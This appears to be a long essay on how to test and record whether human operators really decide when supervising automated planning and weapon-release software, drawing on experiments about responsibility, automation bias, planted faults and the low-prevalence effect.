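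To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play factory inspectors. Each student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed the software's classification. The researchers set how well a student could do alone by adjusting how much the heights of good and bad items overlapped. At best, weaker students could be right about 69% of the time using the rectangles alone, and stronger students about 87%. The software was right either 69% or 87% of the time. (This paper also prints the top of the measure's fraction as *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*X*). It should be *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), though the two are equal in the example above.)

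| Student | Software | Responsibility in theory | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The theoretical figures assume that people make the best possible use of the software. Three of the four measured values were reasonably close to these figures. The fourth, for weaker students with stronger software, was far from its theoretical figure. These students should have followed the light nearly always, but they overruled it so often that they did worse than the software would have done alone. A second experiment produced almost the same result, with a measured value of 43%.

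This is the opposite of automation bias. The students had no joystick to keep them busy, the rectangle was in front of them, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also seem to have overestimated their own ability. Making a high responsibility score the goal would reward this kind of interference, so it is safer to use the score as a warning. A very low score means the operator is mostly passing on the software's decision.

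The second experiment also tested software that could tell good items from bad just as well but flagged items as defective much more readily. It flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones. This raised the theoretical responsibility of weaker students from 12% to 73% and their measured responsibility to 85%. An item with a green light was 99% certain to be good, so the software still saved work, but a red light left the student to decide whether the item was defective. Software that identifies targets could likewise clear the vessels that are almost certainly harmless and leave people to judge the rest.

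The students' feelings of responsibility followed the same pattern as their behavior. Those with weaker ability rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with weaker software and 2.5 with stronger software. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their contribution quite accurately, but they rescaled the ratings before comparing them with the measured values. The comparison therefore shows that the ratings and measured values rose and fell together, but not that the students knew how large their contribution was. The ratings also depended more on how good the software seemed than on what the students had contributed.

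This complicates the moral buffer argument, because some operators who feel that a decision wasn't theirs may be right. Changing the wording on the approval button won't give them more influence. Douer and Meyer's measure can also miss this problem. It assumes that the software is stable and that people know how reliable it is. It also doesn't account for time, so a ten-second veto could get the same theoretical score as a ten-minute one.

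### Blame for what the operator couldn't control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, objects that holding the operator accountable can protect the technology and the company that built it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the controls of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A log that contains only the operator's name and a click would make it easy to blame the operator in this way.

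Several experiments support this worry. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people divided responsibility among a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer, and blamed the driver for crashes that the driver couldn't reasonably have avoided. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged supervisors more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Adding a supervisor therefore gives people someone to punish, even if that person has little control over the system.

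People who watch an operator may also underestimate how much the software contributes. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the inspection task with 30 pairs of students, in which one student did the task and the other watched. When the software improved, the students doing the task lowered their rating of their own responsibility from 4.5 to 2.5 out of 7, while the observers lowered their rating of the other student's responsibility only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers were students rather than managers, but Douer and Meyer mention an earlier study of a factory control room in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

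Outsiders take some account of automation when they judge a person's responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 when AI's part was small to 4.44 when it was moderate and 3.87 when it was large. The scenarios specified how much authority the human had, but accident investigators often have to work that out from incomplete records.

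Elish's objection doesn't mean that operators should never answer for their decisions, since accountability sometimes improves checking. It means that blame should match what the operator could have done. The phrase "meaningful human control" is useful here if it means that a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. When one of these is missing, the investigation should move to whoever removed it:

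| What the operator had | Example | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | The screen never displayed the message that the boat was friendly | The people who designed the display or supplied its data |
| Too little time | Two alerts arrived together with ten seconds for both | The people who set the countdown and the number of vehicles |
| Too little authority | Orders required approval of every attack the planner proposed | The commander who gave the orders |
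| Enough of all three | The operator read the message and approved the attack anyway | The operator |

An operator may have had enough information on the screen but too little time to find it, in which case several people share the blame. The designer and customer can still agree on how to assign responsibility before the system enters service, when nobody has a mistake to defend yet.

### What the rules require

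Rules on autonomous weapons leave much of this undecided. Douer and Meyer quote the central requirement of the main U.S. policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, that the design of a weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. A commander who chooses the area, the period and the type of target in advance may be exercising an appropriate level of judgment.

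Douer and Meyer also write that U.S. policy limits fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. This overstates the limit even in the version of the policy they quote, which allowed senior officials to approve other uses after a special review.

The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements would cover a display that reports the current level of automation, and they arguably rule out a "ready" command that fires in one mode and only prepares in another. They don't require evidence that operators catch wrong recommendations.

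A group of government experts at the United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group must draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so a single country can hold it up. Its mandate runs to a review conference in November 2026, and its drafts bind no one until states adopt them. The existing law of war still applies to the people who plan and order attacks, whatever software they use.

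Douer and Meyer criticize policies that simply keep a human in the loop, because a system can satisfy them while the operator contributes almost nothing. They point out that the same problem arises outside the military. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An organization can add an employee to the process, but that employee may have little to go on except the software's recommendation.

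A designer therefore has to turn "appropriate" into testable requirements. For a weapon release, the specification might require that the screen show the latest image and the source of the "hostile" label, that 19 out of 20 trained operators be able to finish the checks before the deadline, and that a refusal stop the attack in every mode.

### What a decision log has to record

Nobody can match blame to an operator's information, time and authority without a record of all three. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, recommends logging who gave each approval and when. This is a sensible start, but it mainly establishes whom to blame. The post also suggests that someone who approves a recommendation marked as low-confidence can't later just blame the software. That is fair if the operator could investigate the doubt. Otherwise, a manufacturer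 could mark every recommendation "low-confidence" and leave operators to take the blame.

The log should also preserve what the operator could see, what relevant information was available elsewhere, how long the operator had, and what else needed attention. Suppose OPS-USERS proposes sending a helicopter to look at contact 14, an unidentified boat. A message has described the boat as friendly without using its number, so the software didn't put the message beside the proposal. A useful entry might look like this:

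| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Send Helicopter 2 to contact 14 and interrupt the north bay search |
| Software | Planner version 3.2, approval required |
| Operator | Operator 7, on watch since 12:00, free to approve, refuse or edit |
| Time available | Displayed at 14:05:10, expired at 14:06:10 |
| On the screen | Label "unknown" from 13:51, position from 13:58, both possible routes |
| Available elsewhere | Chat, 14:02: "The trawler in the north bay is our supply boat." Scrolled out of view at 14:04 |
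| Opened by the operator | Proposal from 14:05:31 to 14:05:43. Chat not opened |
| Other demands | Two identification requests waiting |
| Decision | Approved at 14:05:43, no reason required |
| Result | Image at 14:09 showed a supply boat. Operator changed the label to "friendly" at 14:10 |

This log records that Operator 7 had the authority to refuse the flight and read the proposal for 12 seconds, but that an important message had scrolled off the display while two other requests were waiting. A shorter log would show only that the operator approved a pointless flight. The operator could have opened the chat and might reasonably have to explain why they didn't, but keeping unread messages on the screen is the more useful correction.

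The software can record nearly all of this without the operator typing anything. It should save the screen as it looked at the time of the decision, because a reconstruction may include information that arrived afterward. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer should be able to alter an entry, and later explanations should go in separate, dated notes. Even a complete log can't show whether the operator understood what an open window displayed.

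How managers use the log will affect what operators do. If managers read it only after accidents, they will know how each decision turned out, and the warning signs will look more obvious than they were. They could instead have a few randomly chosen decisions from every shift reviewed, including routine approvals and refusals. Each reviewer would see the saved screen and decide what to do before learning the operator's choice or the result. If most reviewers make the same mistake as the operator, the display or the workload probably needs to change.

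Operators should know about these reviews before their shift, but not which decisions the reviewers will pick. Reviewers should ask what the operator checked and why that seemed sufficient, since the 2000 experiment suggests that people improve at what they expect to justify. If managers use the same log to rank operators by speed, operators will probably approve faster.

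## Testing whether the operator really decides

Reviewers who sample the log at random will find few failures when the planner is usually right. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong and they check 20 a day, they will see a wrong one about every 25 days. To learn sooner whether operators catch bad recommendations, a designer has to insert some deliberately.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments for the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that operators have heard about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. Experiments can show whether the oversight works, but they cost much more and need specialist staff, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. The Act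 leaves out purely military systems, but their designers face the same choice. A checklist seems too weak for weapon release, because the students in the monitoring-aid experiment would have passed one, since they knew that the aid could be wrong and were free to ignore it.

### Planting the faults

The designer starts by listing the decisions that the operator must be able to change, and plants at least one fault in each. For OPS-USERS, the list might look like this:

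| Decision | Planted fault | Evidence the operator can reach | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning vehicles | The planner sends a helicopter to inspect a boat that is already known to be friendly | A chat message newer than the label | Refusing the plan or changing the label before the helicopter leaves |
| Search | The planner stops visiting one corner of the map and sends no prompt | The coverage map | Creating a search task there within ten minutes |
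| Identification | A friendly boat carries the label "hostile" | The latest image | Correcting the label before any attack |
| Weapon release | A friendly boat has moved close to a real target | The map and the latest position reports | Holding fire |

The search fault is a silent failure, so it tests for errors of omission, while the assignment fault tests for errors of commission. A designer could also make the planner gradually worse and record how bad it has become when the operator notices.

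Before the test, a few people should look for each fault without a time limit. If they can't find a fault, the scenario or the display needs fixing, and an operator's failure to catch that fault isn't evidence of automation bias.

Some participants should do the same missions without the recommendation under test but with everything else, including the automatic routing, unchanged. Suppose operators with the recommendation miss 30% of the faults. If operators without it miss 5%, the recommendation is probably causing most of the misses. If they miss 28%, the evidence is hard to see and removing the recommendation won't help much.

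In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. Some students diagnosed faults by hand, and the others had one of three automated aids. The aids improved ordinary performance and reduced workload, but students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual work. The experimenters needed the manual group to measure both the benefits and the later difficulty.

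Test sessions should last as long as real shifts, with faults at random times. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, participants did flight tasks for 30 minutes, and the automation failed once. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who did only the monitoring task did equally well in both periods, so the other tasks seem to have contributed to the difference. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite a decline within about 32 minutes on a simulated targeting task, but add that switching between varied tasks may let attention recover. So a designer can't use a half-hour session to estimate performance in the eighth hour, or even assume that it will be worse.

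### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

When the planner is usually right, careful and careless operators both agree with it most of the time, so agreement can't be used to tell them apart. Operators can also override right plans, so the test designer has to count those overrides separately from overrides of wrong plans. This is possible because the designer knows which recommendations are wrong.

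Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection, the theory behind the earlier measures of sensitivity (telling right advice from wrong) and bias (negative for a readiness to accept). The following figures are illustrative. Each row covers 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| Interface and behavior | Agreement | Correct overrides | Incorrect overrides | Sensitivity | Bias |
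|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current panel, operators read it | 90% | 55 | 45 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Current panel, operators refuse one in ten at random | 90% | 10 | 90 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Current panel with a warning banner | 80% | 75 | 122 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| New panel that shows the evidence | 88% | 75 | 45 | 2.3 | −0.5 |

The top two rows have the same agreement and the same number of overrides, but the operators who read the panel catch more than five times as many wrong plans. The warning banner and the new panel both raise the catch from 55 to 75. The new panel does this by making operators better at telling right plans from wrong ones, whereas the banner only makes them more reluctant to accept any plan, so they refuse 77 more right plans than before.

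The banner may still be worthwhile. It prevents 20 wrong approvals but causes 77 wrong refusals, which is a good trade if a wrong approval is more than about four times as bad as a wrong refusal, as it probably is for a missile. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that usual measures such as accuracy and agreement can't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

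Overall accuracy can also hide a loss on the cases that matter. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. They compared giving people the software's advice with a tiebreak procedure, in which one person and the software decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. They calculated from the existing answers that the tiebreak procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall but about 12 points less accurate when the software was wrong. It was still more accurate overall because the software was right 77% of the time. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might adopt the procedure for weapon release and let more wrong attacks through.

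### How many faults the test needs

Operators who miss 5% of faults would catch *n* independent planted faults in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 59. So if operators catch about 60 such faults without a miss, their miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

One miss raises the number of faults needed to 93, and two raise it to 124. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 faults without a miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 20% to 10% between two interfaces, the designer needs about 200 independent faults for each interface.

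Faults given to the same person aren't independent, because someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of faults by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of faults per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 for no likeness to 1 for identical responses. In the monitoring-aid experiment, *ρ* works out to about 0.24. With that value, a test in which nobody misses anything gives:

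| Operators | Faults each | Equivalent number of independent faults | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 24 | 5 | 61 | 5% |
| 12 | 5 | 31 | 9% |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 24% |

The correction is rough, and trained crews may differ from one another less than students do. Even so, a manufacturer that tests three of its own pilots on 20 faults each has much weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would provide.

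The faults also have to vary. If 60 operators all notice the same chat message about the same boat, the designer still learns very little about whether they would notice stale positions or neglected corners of the map.

### The first failure after a long good run

Planted faults change the behavior they are meant to measure, because an operator who has just caught one will probably check the planner's next proposal more carefully.

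Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured this in *Misuse of automation* (2010) with 88 engineering students and the same life-support simulation. The students trained for about four hours, learned to diagnose faults by hand, and had to pass a test on another day. They then worked with an aid that diagnosed faults and repaired them once the student confirmed. The experimenters said the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told the students to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

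Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, and half didn't. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one:

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early mistake seems to have cut the error rate by about three quarters. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 11 errors, and the 20% could plausibly be anything from about 10% to 35%. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, but 20 diagnoses over two hours are little evidence of the effect of a planner that has worked for months.

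The experimenters stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had looked at. Six of the 11 who followed it hadn't checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened all the relevant readings, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. Designers should copy this step, because all five would have seemed careful from a log of opened windows alone.

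The result also suggests a simple remedy, letting operators experience a failure in training. In the groups that worked longest with the aid, students who had seen an early mistake checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. The difference lasted the whole session.

A test can measure each operator's response to a first failure only once. Later failures measure how well an already suspicious operator performs, so the designer should report those results separately.

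### When real faults are rare

The frequency of failures still matters after the first one. The evidence comes mostly from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in a bag or a tumor in a scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which misses became four times as common when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a simulation where each person handled 300 emails, cyberattacks were also significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages.

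A more accurate planner can make its operator worse at catching the remaining mistakes, but this is rarely a reason to choose a less accurate one. For example, if the planner's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the operator's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, wrong approvals still fall from ten to four per 1,000 proposals.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, earlier research attributes the extra misses mainly to a change in bias. People can distinguish targets about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report one. Some of this is sensible. By the standard formula that Douer and Meyer use, an operator should refuse a recommendation when the evidence favors "wrong" over "right" by at least

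(share of advice that is right / share that is wrong) × (cost of refusing right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice).

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a correct one, operators should need evidence favoring "wrong" by 9 to 1 to reject a recommendation when one in ten is wrong, and by 999 to 1 when one in 1,000 is. But if a wrong attack is 1,000 times as bad as a missed target, the second ratio falls to about 1 to 1. Operators see every day how rare faults are but may go years without seeing the harm one causes, so they will probably adjust much more to the rarity than to the harm.

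A test with frequent faults therefore makes operators look better than they will be on a real shift. Suppose the planner is wrong once in 500 proposals and an operator handles 40 an hour. Waiting for 60 natural faults would take 750 operator-hours. Planting a fault in one proposal out of 20 would cut this to 30 operator-hours, but operators would meet a fault every half hour. A reasonable compromise is to test 60 operators for four quiet hours each and plant one fault late in every session. This takes 240 operator-hours and keeps the faults rare and independent.

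The test should give operators no more feedback than the real job does. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard experiment in which people missed more rare hazards only if they were told after each response whether they had been right. An operator who is told "correct" after nearly every approval is constantly reminded that faults are rare.

### Using planted faults on the job

Frequent faults keep people alert, so a designer might continue to plant them after the system enters service. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Once the screener reports the item, the software shows a message that it was artificial. Screeners who score badly over a month have to retrain.

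Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted trials with students who searched for a letter T among L's. A T appeared on one real trial in ten. Adding 50 planted trials to 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one.

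That limits the value of planted faults as a safeguard against a brittle planner. Drills that include contradictory chat messages may make operators better at noticing them, but operators may still miss failures that no designer imagined. Other results are also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no advantage in sensitivity over having two people screen each image, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but raised false alarms.

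If drills are run on live vehicles, an operator might dismiss a strange but real event as another drill. The software would have to block every planted order before it reached a vehicle and reveal the drill immediately afterward. Even with these safeguards, planted attack recommendations belong in a simulator, where a software error can't cause a real attack.

### How far laboratory results carry over

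Training doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. But they were searching images, which is a different task from checking a schedule against a chat message.

Unlike most of the students with the monitoring aid, who relied on it too much, the people in Berger and colleagues' analysis relied on software too little. The ten datasets include decisions by dermatologists and by doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy. Across all the datasets, when people's own answer differed from the software's, they adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. The pattern held in every dataset.

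The two results are compatible. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's own answer conflicted with the advice, so each person had an answer to defend. The students with the monitoring aid were busy with a joystick and may never have formed an answer. An operator on OPS-USERS could be in either situation within the same hour, so a designer shouldn't assume from published results which way operators will err.

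The hardest difference to correct for is that the harm in a test is simulated. Operators might check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, or they might become flustered. They also know during a test that somebody is watching. Experience outside the laboratory suggests that real danger may not be enough to keep people attentive. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Tesla's then president said that while testing Autopilot on the road, he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, although he knew this was "not a recommended use."

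Student experiments are probably better for choosing between two interfaces than for predicting how many faults a crew will miss. If students make half as many wrong approvals with one panel as with another, that panel will often be better for crews too. Estimating the miss rate requires trained operators, the real interface and full shifts. None of the experiments described here planted rare faults for professional crews supervising several vehicles over a whole shift, so a manufacturer that claims a particular miss rate should support the claim with its own test.

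### Warning signs after deployment

Once the system is in service, nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong, so managers have to rely on weaker evidence from the decision log.

Very short approval times are the easiest to find. If an image takes two seconds to load and an operator approves the proposal in one, the operator can't have looked at the image after the proposal appeared. The operator may already have been watching that vehicle, though, so the manager should check which windows were open beforehand. A long approval time isn't evidence of reading, because the operator may have been busy elsewhere. A more informative test compares approval times for proposals that conflict with a recent message against times for those that don't. Operators who read both the message and the proposal should usually take longer when the two conflict.

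A manager can't interpret a high acceptance rate without knowing how often the planner is wrong. Suppose operators accept 998 of 1,000 proposals. If about ten proposals were wrong, operators caught at most two of them, but if only one or two were wrong, operators may have caught them all. Reviewers can estimate the planner's error rate by judging a random sample of cases before seeing what the planner proposed. Setting a minimum number of overrides would be a mistake, because operators could meet it by refusing good plans.

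A few operators may also make most of the overrides. Suppose 12 operators made 60 overrides in a month, and two of them made 45. Those two may be the only ones reading the proposals, or they may distrust the planner. They may also work the shifts with the worst weather, when the planner makes more mistakes. The manager can check this last explanation by changing the roster.

If most of the 45 overrides were correct, the other ten operators are probably approving similar mistakes. But the manager often can't tell from the log whether an override was correct, because nobody carries out a refused plan. The manager could add the refused plans to the regular blind reviews, mixed with proposals that the other ten approved, and see which ones the reviewers would have refused.
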